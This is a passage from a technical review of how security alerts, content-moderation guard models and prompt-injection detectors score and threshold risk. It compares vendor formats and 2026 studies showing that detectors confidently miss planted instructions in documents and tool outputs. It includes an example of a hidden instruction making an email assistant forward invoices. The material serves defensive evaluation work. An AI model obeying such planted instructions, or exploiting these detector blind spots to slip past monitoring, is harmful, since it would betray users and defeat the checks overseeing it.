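where N is the number of past incidents, n the number that contained the component, and f how often it occurs in this incident. The frequency formula is for an incident of average size. With natural logarithms, a component found in 1% of past incidents adds about 4.6 if it occurs once. One found in half of them adds only about 1.7 even if it occurs ten times, so a noisy detector can't push an incident up the queue just by repeating itself.

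Rare components aren't always important, so Microsoft's security researchers can multiply a component's rarity by a number from 0.1 to 2. They mostly use this to reduce the weight of unreliable or uninformative components. The system also counts only the three rarest components of each type from any one alert, because a few alerts list dozens of attack techniques.

Analysts see a whole-number score capped at 100 and the components that contributed most to it. The ranking uses the exact, uncapped score, so two incidents that both show 100 can still be in a meaningful order, though only about 3% of queues in one sample had any incident at the cap.

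To test the ranking, security researchers went through the queues of 1,000 organisations and, without seeing any of the rankings, picked the incidents that analysts should look at first. The table shows how many of each method's top ten incidents were also in the researchers' top ten.

| Order of the queue | Agreement with experts' top ten |
|---|---|
| Random | 9.5% |
| Time | 13.7% |
| Number of alerts | 46.7% |
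| Highest severity | 52.1% |
| Rarity and frequency only | 78.6% |
| Full score | 92.8% |

As in the tests by Uetz and colleagues, severity was far better than nothing but left much to improve. Most of the gain from 78.6% to 92.8% came from the researchers' adjustments to individual components. If the researchers and the people who reviewed the queues had similar ideas about what is urgent, that could explain some of the agreement. Agreement with experts also doesn't show that analysts would stop more attacks.

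Data on what customers did are less conclusive. Analysts opened the details of incidents in the new ranking's top ten 5.8% more often than those in the top ten by severity, counting only incidents with a high severity or a score of at least 80. But their queues were already in the new order, and people tend to open whatever is near the top. Analysts switched to another order in only 2.6% of sessions, which may mean that they were satisfied or just that people leave defaults alone. Of 17 customers who answered a survey, 10 said the scores reflected priority and 6 said they partly did. All 17 said the listed components helped them understand the score.

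Those components matter because the score combines evidence of an attack with the importance of what it affects. Moran proposes a ranking formula that at least keeps the inputs separate:

priority = c + κσ log₁₀(h)

where c is severity, σ is the uncertainty about that severity, h is the detector's confidence between 0 and 1, and κ is how much the organisation wants to penalise doubtful alerts. Take σ as 2. With κ at 1, an alert with severity 9.8 and confidence 0.1 gets 7.8 and ranks above one with severity 7.2 and confidence 0.9, which gets about 7.1. With κ at 2, the scores are 5.8 and about 7.0, and the order reverses. An organisation can therefore choose how to trade severity against confidence, which a vendor's single score would have fixed in advance.

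In Moran's tests on two public datasets, the formula ranked alerts much better than simpler methods when the detector was unreliable, but about as well as they did when the detector was good. Moran assigned the importance of each target artificially, so the tests don't show how well the formula would work with a real organisation's priorities.

### Whether a better format cures fatigue

Ranking puts false alerts lower in the queue but doesn't remove them. In the dataset with 44 real alerts, the top tenth of the ranked list contains about 919 alerts, 43 of them real. An analyst could find nearly all the real alerts by reading only that tenth, but 95% of the alerts they read would still be false. Analysts could still become fatigued if they behave like the participants in Manzey and colleagues' experiment.

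The strict two-state alarm is the best evidence that false alarms matter more than format. It gave less information than the graded alarms, but people trusted it enough to act on it every time. Neither Uetz and colleagues nor Freitas and colleagues measured fatigue, so it isn't known whether a better ranking would have a similar effect on analysts.

Alert fatigue has causes other than volume and false alarms. Moran reports that Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts want alerts to be reliable and explainable, and to include context. Uetz and colleagues also mention badly designed screens and information scattered across different systems. Listing the reasons for each alert, as Microsoft's output does, could make alerts quicker to dismiss, even if their number stays the same.

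Raising the threshold also means missing more real problems. In the chemical plant, the strict alarm missed about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, while the lenient one missed only 1. Risk-based alerting avoids part of this trade-off because it records weak events without interrupting anyone and can count them toward a later alert. But it only works for attacks that leave several traces. If a hidden instruction makes an email assistant forward ten invoices in a single message, there may be only one low-severity event, and the total would never reach the threshold.

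## Content moderation: severity levels, category scores and a middle category

Content moderation systems check posts, prompts and chatbot replies for material such as threats, hate speech or instructions for self-harm. Unlike risk-based alerting, they usually have to judge each item as it arrives. They also serve customers who disagree about what to allow. A military history forum and a children's game need different rules about violence, even if they use the same detector.

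### Severity levels at Microsoft

Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's moderation service, rates text and images for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Its predecessor gave only a yes-or-no classification for each type of content, according to the *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*. *Harm categories* explains that the newer service's severity levels reflect how serious the consequences of showing the content would be. In Defender for Cloud, severity reflects confidence instead.

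The full scale for text runs from 0 to 7. Customers can ask for a shortened scale that merges each pair of neighbouring levels into the lower one, leaving 0, 2, 4 and 6. Images get only the shortened scale. For violence, level 4 includes threats and violent fantasies, while level 5 includes direct instructions for harming particular people. A fiction site can therefore allow the fantasies and block the instructions only on the full scale.

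In Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, the levels are safe, low, medium and high. Customers choose a cutoff for each category, and a cutoff of "medium" flags both medium and high content. The "low" cutoff flags the most content, but Microsoft describes it as the "least restrictive setting" and "high" as the most restrictive. A customer who relied on those descriptions would choose the opposite of what they wanted.

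A severity level also doesn't determine the right response. One of Microsoft's examples of low-severity text comes from someone who has had thoughts of self-harm since a friend's suicide and is asking for advice. A filter with the cutoff at "low" would flag this message, but blocking it could do more harm than showing it. Customers also can't tell from the level how confident the classifier was, for example whether a 4 was nearly a 2.

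### Category scores at OpenAI

OpenAI's free moderation service returns an overall flag, plus a yes-or-no flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of 13 categories. OpenAI's *Moderation* defines the score as the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content. In its example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags it only for violence. A less harmful image, such as a cartoon fight, could score higher for violence because the score doesn't measure severity. Only the choice of categories reflects severity, since some of them, such as graphic violence and instructions for self-harm, cover the more serious cases.

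The service can flag content that scores below 0.5. In the forum post *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that it flagged an image for violence at a score of 0.35. This is lower than the war film's unflagged score for graphic violence, so the cutoffs apparently differ between categories. Developers can also apply their own cutoffs to the scores. OpenAI recommends using the scores as signals for an application's own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, partly because even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

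It is less clear whether those custom thresholds will keep working after a model update. OpenAI announced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that its scores now more accurately represented the probability of a violation and would be more consistent across future models. It added on its developer forum, in *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, that existing thresholds "should work very similarly" with later models. But OpenAI warns in its current guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

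With calibrated scores, some thresholds would hold up better than others when the model changes. If a developer derives a threshold of 0.1 from how bad each kind of mistake is, that threshold stays right for any calibrated model. If the developer chose 0.1 because it sent about 200 posts a day to reviewers, an equally well-calibrated new model could send 400.

One forum user ran the same text through the old and new models. The harassment score rose from 0.46 to 0.89, while the graphic violence score fell from 0.46 to 0.18. A threshold of 0.3 for graphic violence would have caught the text before the update and missed it afterwards. This update introduced calibrated scores, so the comparison doesn't test OpenAI's promise about later models. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still describes the model from September 2024, so developers may not have had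 a later one to test. It reports how well the model ranks content in each category, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. It gives no figures for calibration, so developers have to check calibration on their own data.

### How Meta orders human review

Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes a system that may remove content automatically when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and otherwise queues the content for human reviewers. The system orders the queue by how harmful the content is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules, rather than chronologically. Meta, Facebook's parent company, listed the same three factors in November 2024.

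Suppose one post has a 30% chance of breaking the rules and 100,000 people will see it in the next hour, while another has a 95% chance and 200 people will see it. If both would do the same harm per viewer, the expected number of harmful views is 30,000 for the first post and 190 for the second. A reviewer should start with the first, though a queue sorted by likelihood would put it last. If the system stores likelihood and audience size separately, it can also move the second post up the queue when it goes viral, without the classifier scoring it again.

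Meta describes severity as how likely the content is to lead to harm, which leaves out how bad the harm would be. It also doesn't explain how it weighs the three factors, so outsiders can't check whether the order makes sense.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen team, sorts prompts and replies into three groups. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) defines "unsafe" content as harmful in most settings and "safe" content as harmless in most settings. Content is "controversial" if its harmfulness depends on the context or if different applications would treat it differently.

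The team had few examples of controversial content, so it created the label from disagreements between models:

1. It split its training data, which had safe and unsafe labels, into two halves.
2. On each half, it trained a strict model and a loose model by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The team had noticed that these proportions affect how a model treats borderline cases.
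3. Each pair of models labelled the half it hadn't trained on. If the strict model and the loose model disagreed about an item, the item became "controversial".
4. The team then used a larger model to help clean up errors in the labels.

Customers can treat controversial content as safe or unsafe, depending on how strict their policies are. The table shows results for the largest version of Qwen3Guard on sets of English prompts. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe items caught, and a perfect score is 100.

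| Test set | F1, strict | F1, loose |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.9 | 85.6 |
| Average, including two easier sets | 86.2 | 86.3 |

The Aegis labellers followed a stricter policy than those who labelled ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset, so no single setting suits all three. The team also trained a mid-sized version with only safe and unsafe labels, which scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With the middle label, a model of the same size scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode. The middle label lets each customer choose between these modes instead of relying on one threshold the developer sets for everyone.

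The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 on English prompts, using whichever mode scored higher on each test set. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, a rival with only one setting. Choosing the mode afterwards is fair if a customer already knows which policy it wants, but overstates how well the model would do for a customer who doesn't.

The choice of mode also matters much less for replies than for prompts. On replies, the largest model averages 83.6 in strict mode and 82.4 in loose mode. The team suggests that people disagree more about prompts because some want to block risky questions at once, while others would let them through and check the answer.

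The report calls the three labels severity levels, but "controversial" doesn't mean moderately harmful. The label doesn't show whether two models disagreed about an item because people would too or because it is hard to classify. A customer can settle the first kind of case by choosing a policy, but the second kind needs a better reviewer.

### Scores with adjustable strictness

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, replace the labels with a severity score from 0 to 100, so each customer can choose how strict to be. To test it, they built FlexBench, a set of 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies that human annotators sorted into five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict policy allows only benign content, the moderate policy also allows low, and the loose policy allows everything below high.

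Most public training data is labeled only as safe or unsafe, so the researchers had a large language model score each example using a rubric. The model picks one of five severity levels, with base scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, then adds or subtracts a few points for details such as clear intent. Like CVSS scores, the results look continuous but start from a choice between categories.

The researchers then rescaled the scores of examples labelled safe to 0–40 and the scores of those labelled unsafe to 40–100. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a safe example and 82 for an unsafe one. They call this step calibration, but the scores aren't probabilities. A score of 82 is meant to indicate severe content, not an 82% chance of a violation.

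They trained FlexGuard, which is based on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, to imitate these scores and the reasoning behind them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for getting close. It gained or lost one point for the category of harm, and up to two points for the score:

score reward = 2 − 4 × |predicted − target| / largest possible error

If the target is 82, a prediction of 70 gets a reward of about 1.4, and a prediction of 20 gets about -1. If the reward depended only on whether the prediction fell on the correct side of the safe/unsafe threshold, all predictions on the same side would get the same reward, however far they were from the target.

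The table compares F1 on FlexBench's prompts. "Tuned" means that the researchers chose a separate cutoff for each policy using other labelled examples.

| Detector | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 82.6 | 71.4 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 58.0 | 64.7 | 66.7 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, tuned probability | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 75.1 |
| BingoGuard, tuned severity level | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
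| FlexGuard, cutoffs at 20, 40 and 60 | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 80.3 |
| FlexGuard, tuned | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 81.8 |

Qwen3Guard's probability is also a continuous score, but it measures how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. A mild insult and a detailed plan for a massacre could both score 0.99. A looser policy should allow mild content, but raising the cutoff instead allows content with a lower probability of being unsafe. FlexGuard does better mainly because its score measures severity, which is what the policies differ on.

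The researchers' other experiments support this. They trained one version on only safe and unsafe labels, and another on random scores that were low for safe examples and high for unsafe ones. Their averages on prompts were almost the same, 64.3 and 64.6, so a finer scale didn't help by itself. Training on the rubric's adjusted scores, before any reinforcement learning, raised the average to 77.9.

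FlexBench doesn't show that a score from 0 to 100 is better than five tiers. All three of its policies set their cutoffs at boundaries between tiers, so a detector that always chose the right tier would apply every policy without error. With fixed cutoffs at 20, 40 and 60, FlexGuard is in effect a tiered detector, and it averages 80.3. Tuning the cutoffs, which requires the finer score, adds only 1.5 points. A finer score would be more useful to a customer whose cutoff falls inside a tier, but Ding and colleagues didn't test that.

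The comparison with other detectors also favours FlexGuard in some ways. FlexGuard learned from the same kind of rubric that the annotators used, and the annotators were correcting labels suggested by an AI model. Some of the other detectors' tuned cutoffs were poor. With its tuned cutoff, the guard model WildGuard scored 54.6 on replies under the moderate policy, the same as a detector that flags everything, compared with 77.5 at its default setting. Part of each detector's decline from the strict policy to the loose one also comes from the test itself, because F1 tends to fall as unsafe content becomes rarer, and the unsafe share of FlexBench drops from 50% to 25%.

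On public test sets with fixed labels, FlexGuard had no such lead. It averaged 84.0 on prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard's loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4. On replies it averaged 88.3, against 87.6 for Qwen3Guard. A customer whose policy never changes would gain little by switching to FlexGuard.

### Whether guard models' confidence can be trusted

Customers who use a guard model's probability to decide what to block or review need that probability to be calibrated. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found none well calibrated. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.144 for prompts (WildGuard) and 0.114 for replies (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their answers with 90–100% confidence, far more often than their accuracy justified.

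Jailbreaks made this worse. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but an ECE of 0.349, so it classified most of the prompts correctly, but its confidence was a poor guide to how often it was right. Some models also reacted to superficial cues. The first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, gave a blank input a 76% chance of being safe, but gave the single word "unsafe" only an 18% chance.

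Simple corrections helped only a little. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a constant, which makes its probabilities less extreme without changing their order. Liu and colleagues chose the constant using one dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 0.144 to 0.140, and MD-Judge's on replies rose from 0.114 to 0.145. Another method, which corrects for the bias a model shows on a blank input, improved most models' calibration on prompts but raised WildGuard's ECE to 0.241. Calibration may be easier to fix than ranking, but a correction tuned on a different dataset can't be relied on to fix it.

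Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tried a different kind of guard model. Most guards read the text and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". Their model, LLaDA-Guard, hides some of the words and tries to fill them in, once on the assumption that the text is safe and once on the assumption that it is unsafe. It then compares how well each assumption predicted the real words:

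s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

A positive s means that "unsafe" explains the text better. The formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ) turns s into a probability, so an s of 2 gives 0.88. The formula assumes that half of all texts are unsafe, so the result needs the base-rate correction described earlier.

The table shows averages across datasets outside LLaDA-Guard's training data. Ranking measures how well each model places unsafe items above safe ones, and 100 is perfect.

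| Guard model | Ranking | F1 | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 0.138 |
| WildGuard | 92.7 | 84.8 | 0.109 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 0.095 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7 | 84.9 | 0.0875 |

Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking but had the worst calibration of the four, while Llama Guard 3 was the worst at ranking and had the second-best calibration. The prompt also had less effect on how LLaDA-Guard rated replies. When the researchers attached the same safe replies to unsafe prompts instead of safe ones, the share that Qwen3Guard rated unsafe rose by 42 percentage points, compared with 6 for LLaDA-Guard.

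Some of Qwen3Guard's apparent miscalibration may come from differences in policy. Lek and colleagues ran it in strict mode, and its highest ECE, 0.269, was on OpenAI's dataset, whose labels are more permissive. A model that correctly estimated the chance of breaking a strict policy would still look overconfident on that dataset. The probability of a violation depends on the policy, so customers have to check calibration against their own rules.

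LLaDA-Guard's method also may not be what improved its calibration. When the researchers had the same trained model predict the words "safe" and "unsafe" directly, ranking and F1 got worse, but they didn't report the effect on calibration. The method is also slower, because the model processes each text six times by default.

LLaDA-Guard's ECE also varied widely around its average. It was 0.019 on one set of replies, but 0.160 on OpenAI's prompts and 0.151 on a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. For a customer who blocks at 0.5, errors of about 0.15 affect only borderline cases, but they are about 30 times the payments assistant's review threshold of 0.005.

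## Prompt-injection detectors and the reliability of their scores

A prompt-injection detector judges only whether a text is an attempt to take control of the AI system that reads it, whereas a content moderation system checks for many kinds of harm. Vendors report the detector's judgement in quite different formats, and tests published in 2026 suggest that the underlying scores are often a poor guide to how likely a text is to be an attack.

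### What the products report

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for other companies' websites, scores each prompt from 1 to 99. Its *Prompt injection detection* divides the scores into three ranges: 1–19 indicates a high likelihood of an attack, 20–49 a moderate likelihood and 50–99 a low one. It explains that a yes-or-no answer would suit blatant attacks but not ambiguous prompts, such as a creative-writing request that happens to resemble an attack. A score lets customers choose a threshold that matches their tolerance for risk.

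Cloudflare's example rules block prompts that score below 20 and require an extra check for those below 40. Together they block, check or allow each prompt, like the policy for the payments assistant. Another rule blocks anything below 30 if the request also seems to come from a bot. Thresholds of 30 and 40 fall inside the moderate range, so a customer who saw only the names of the ranges couldn't use rules with those thresholds.

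Cloudflare suggests choosing a threshold by logging prompts that score below 40, reading them, and adjusting the threshold before starting to block. This works well for finding false alarms, but it misses attacks with higher scores, such as 80, because the log contains only prompts that triggered the rule.

OpenAI's Guardrails checks the actions an AI agent is about to take and the data that its tools return. According to OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a language model gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that an action doesn't fit the user's request. The guardrail triggers if the confidence reaches a threshold that the developer sets, which is 0.7 in OpenAI's example. The output also includes the threshold, the user's goal and a description of the action. Using 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them attacks, OpenAI reports how well the confidence ranks attacks above other conversations,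 but not whether a confidence of 0.7 means a 70% chance of being right.

The prompt-injection detector from Galileo, which sells tools for testing and monitoring AI applications, used to label the type of attack but now gives a percentage instead. Galileo tells customers to replace rules that relied on the labels with numeric thresholds. Customers can adjust how strict these thresholds are, but they no longer learn what type of attack the detector found. Galileo describes the percentage as the chance that the input contains an injection, but its published benchmarks include only F1 scores, which don't measure whether those percentages are accurate.

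Google's Model Armor has three settings: "High", "Medium and above" and "Low and above". Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* explains that these are levels of confidence, not severity. "High" flags only near-certain violations, so it blocks the least. In one table in the overview, Google suggests that "Low and above" may suit prompt injection because missed attacks are so harmful, but in the best practices it recommends starting with "High" or "Medium and above" to limit false positives. In a beta version of the API, Google Cloud treats an unspecified level as "Low and above", the setting with the most false positives.

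Azure Prompt Shields returns only true or false values for whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text, so a document that barely counted as an attack gets the same result as a blatant one. Customers can choose to block attacks or just annotate them. Microsoft suggests that customers with too many false alarms annotate instead of blocking, or exempt trusted sources.

| Product | What the receiver gets | Strictest setting |
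|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Score from 1 to 99 | Highest threshold |
| OpenAI Guardrails | Confidence from 0 to 1 and a flag | Lowest threshold |
| Galileo | Score from 0% to 100% | Lowest threshold |
| Model Armor | Flag at or above the chosen level | "Low and above" |
| Prompt Shields | True or false | No threshold to choose |

A team that moved from Cloudflare to Galileo and kept its rule of blocking prompts that score below 30 would block harmless prompts and let attacks through.

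### Misses that look safe

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested what happens when a team sets a detector's threshold on one kind of text and then uses it on another. The three detectors were a classifier from the security company ProtectAI and the 86-million and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. For each, Biswas found the threshold that flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in a public dataset. These thresholds were very low, at 0.028 for ProtectAI's model and 0.004 and 0.021 for Meta's.

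Biswas then tested the detectors on five datasets without changing the thresholds. The first was the original dataset. The next two contained documents with planted instructions, which either added scams and misinformation or changed how the AI system did its task. The fourth contained jailbreaks, and the fifth contained only harmless prompts with words that are common in attacks. The table shows the share of attacks that each detector missed.

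| Test set | ProtectAI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Documents, scams and misinformation | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Documents, changed task | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

On the harmless prompts, the detectors raised false alarms for 46%, 19% and 13%.

Biswas also measured how confidently each detector classified the attacks it missed as harmless. The paper calls this measure "severity", but "confidence of misses" is a clearer name because the measure has nothing to do with harm. It is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks, where p is the detector's score. If a detector misses three attacks that it scored 0.001, 0.002 and 0.006, its confidence of misses is 0.997. In every test with at least ten misses, the result was between 0.99 and 1.00.

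The low thresholds explain much of this. A detector with a threshold of 0.004 only misses attacks that it scores below 0.004, so its confidence that a missed attack is benign must be above 0.996. Biswas acknowledges the problem and checked how far below the thresholds the missed attacks scored. They averaged about 0.001 to 0.007, between a thirtieth and half of the detector's threshold.

Biswas ran the planted instructions on two small open models with no other defence, and about 42% of the instructions worked. The attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as the ones they caught. ProtectAI's model and the larger Prompt Guard missed 53–68% of the successful attacks, and the smaller Prompt Guard missed almost all of them.

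Confident errors also occur in content moderation. Lek and colleagues counted how often guard models were wrong with more than 90% confidence, and found that Qwen3Guard made these errors more often than their own LLaDA-Guard.

### How rare attacks disappear from the average

Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't depend on a threshold and is usually calculated over attacks and harmless items pooled together. Biswas also calculated it for the attacks alone, where it equals the average distance between the scores and 1. On the documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a pooled ECE of 0.062, which looks good, but an attack-only ECE of 0.907, so its average score for an attack was only 0.093.

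That test set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents. A detector that scored every document zero would have a pooled error of 60/838, or 0.072, so it would look almost as well calibrated as Prompt Guard. The other set had 150 attacks among 928 documents. Scoring them all zero would give a pooled error of 0.162, and both Prompt Guards had 0.159.

The pooled error can hide missed attacks because of how it weights the bins.

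1. In the ECE formula given earlier, each bin contributes (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − sᵢ|. Multiplying out, this is the gap between the number of attacks in the bin and the sum of its scores, divided by the total number of items, N.
2. Suppose the detector scores m attacks close to zero. Each one adds 1 to the number of attacks in its bin, so it changes the pooled error by at most 1/N compared with a harmless item with the same score.
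3. All m attacks together change the pooled error by at most m/N.
4. Now add harmless items that the detector correctly scores near zero. N grows while m stays the same, so m/N shrinks towards zero.
5. The confidence of misses is an average over the missed attacks only, so the extra harmless items don't change it.

If one email in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that misses every attack by scoring it zero adds at most 0.001 to its pooled error.

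Even a perfectly calibrated detector can have a high attack-only error. A detector that gave all 838 documents the base rate of 0.072 as their score would have a pooled error of zero and an attack-only error of 0.928. A high attack-only error shows that attacks get low scores, which could be due to poor calibration, poor ranking or both.

In Biswas's measurements on the documents with scams and misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard ranked attacks fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.894, but the useful information was in the differences between very small scores. It caught 47 of the 60 attacks at its threshold of 0.004. The attacks' average score was 0.093, so at most 11 can have scored 0.5 or higher, and a customer who used 0.5 as the threshold would have missed at least 49.

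On the documents with a changed task, the three detectors' AUROCs were only 0.42 to 0.63. When Biswas reset their thresholds to flag 1% of the harmless documents in this set, they missed 96–100% of the attacks. A general-purpose model judging the same texts ranked them well (AUROC 0.909) but still missed 80.5% of the attacks at its original threshold. A better threshold could help that model, but the three detectors would need to learn to recognise these attacks.

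### Good rankings that fail at strict thresholds

Harmless inputs are so common that a detector usually has to run at a very low false-positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compares detectors ranging from simple word statistics to fine-tuned language models. On the largest set of unfamiliar prompts, a fine-tuned RoBERTa model had an AUROC of 0.84 but caught only 10% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

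They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that used the same ProtectAI model as Biswas. On a set whose harmless prompts contained attack-like wording, it caught no attacks at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.3% at a 5% rate. On the more conventional set, it caught a third of attacks at the 5% rate and did better than the other leading detectors at these low false-positive rates.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch few attacks at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over the whole ranking of scores, while a strict threshold uses only the top. Suppose two of 100 harmless prompts score higher than every attack and the other 98 score lower. The AUROC is 0.98, but a detector that may flag only one harmless prompt can't catch any attacks. Something similar happened in OpenAI's benchmark, where the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught nothing at a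 1% false-positive rate. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration is largely to blame for this gap, though they didn't measure it. Poor calibration in the usual sense can't be the cause, because the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, and an order-preserving correction wouldn't change it.

A model's low confidence in its own answer is a similarly limited warning sign. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, found that confidence scores ranked hijacked answers below normal ones well, but an alarm set to a 5% false-positive rate still missed many hijacked answers.

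### The same score on different inputs

Biswas took the documents from the BIPIA benchmark, and Prompt Guard does much better on other data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on BIPIA and on the kind of data that AI agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and product records. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, to produce outputs that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the calls and labelled the outputs that had changed as attacks. The table shows the share of attacks caught by some of the detectors at a 1% false-positive rate.

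| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 31.7% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard, the best detector on BIPIA, was almost useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA, though not the attacks in this test. Horizon-Labs had trained on data resembling what agents receive, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources that could be checked. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form. The results slightly favour the detectors, because Liu used the same harmless outputs to choose each threshold and to measure false positives.

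At their default thresholds, the detectors flagged from none to more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. PIGuard gave a score of 1.00 to a bank tool's message that a password had been updated. It flagged about 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs but would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because a task can involve several outputs and one false alarm stops it. Detectors with many false alarms on one agent benchmark also tended to have many on the other, but false alarms on ordinary text did not predict false alarms on the agent benchmarks. A team can therefore learn a lot about a detector by running it on harmless data from its own agent, without any attacks.

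The meaning of a score can also depend on the document's length. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that splits documents into short windows and flags a document if any window passes the threshold. If each window has a probability p of a false alarm and the windows are independent, a harmless document with N windows is flagged with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1%, that is about 10% for ten windows and 98% for the 402 windows of a 2,000-word document. Keeping the long document's rate at 1% would require a per-window rate of about 1 in 40,000. The detector still ranked long documents almost perfectly, so the problem was the threshold. Real windows overlap and aren't independent, so the false-alarm rate would rise less steeply with length.

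Retraining can also change what a score means. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same detector five times, changing only the random starting point. The best threshold on their validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the five versions performed about equally well at their own best thresholds. A customer who kept a threshold of 0.5 through an update could end up with a much stricter or looser detector without knowing it.

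### Allow, defer or block

A common way to deal with unreliable scores is to act automatically only when the detector's confidence is high, and to send the remaining cases to a better reviewer. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested such policies on 47,611 examples. They compared the two Prompt Guards with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which they asked to state a probability, and with Jev, a commercial model that its maker says was trained to produce calibrated probabilities. They chose the prompts, corrections and reviewer's threshold beforehand, using separate data.

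| Detector | AUROC | Attacks missed at 0.5 | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.714 | 90.8% | 0.801 | 0.607 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.757 | 93.2% | 0.821 | 0.571 |
| Jev | 0.871 | 64.9% | 0.541 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.897 | 17.1% | 0.221 | 0.269 |

The larger Prompt Guard's ECE of 0.821 is much higher than the 0.062 that Biswas measured on documents with scams and misinformation, mainly because attacks made up 88% of Lan and colleagues' set and only 7% of Biswas's. On Lan and colleagues' BIPIA data, which had 36,075 attacks and only 53 harmless examples, the same model's ECE was 0.984. With so few harmless examples to offset the missed attacks, the pooled error is nearly the same as the error on attacks alone.

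Temperature scaling reduced both Prompt Guards' ECE without improving their AUROC or catching any more attacks at 0.5. The method converts a score p into log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), divides by a constant T, and converts back:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Scaling divides every score's log-odds by the same positive number, T, so the scores stay in the same order. With T at 4, scores of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.24 and 0.27. A score of 0.5 doesn't change because its log-odds are zero, and no other score crosses it. Inputs also keep their order of uncertainty, measured as distance from 0.5, so the same ones go to the reviewer first. The larger Prompt Guard missed 39,119 attacks at a threshold of 0.5. Scaling raised their average score from 0.011 to 0.287, but the model still missed all of them.

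Scaling could change decisions at other thresholds, such as the payments assistant's 0.005. But a single constant doesn't suit every kind of input. For the larger Prompt Guard, scaling reduced the ECE on two of the four datasets and raised it on the other two. The ECE rose from 0.070 to 0.295 on a small set of harmless prompts and from 0.179 to 0.342 on a set of human-written attacks.

Lan and colleagues then used the Prompt Guards and Jev as first-stage detectors, with GPT-5.5 as the reviewer. They sent GPT-5.5 the most uncertain inputs first and continued until the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks.

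| First-stage detector | Inputs deferred | Harmless inputs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 91.89% | 40.55% |
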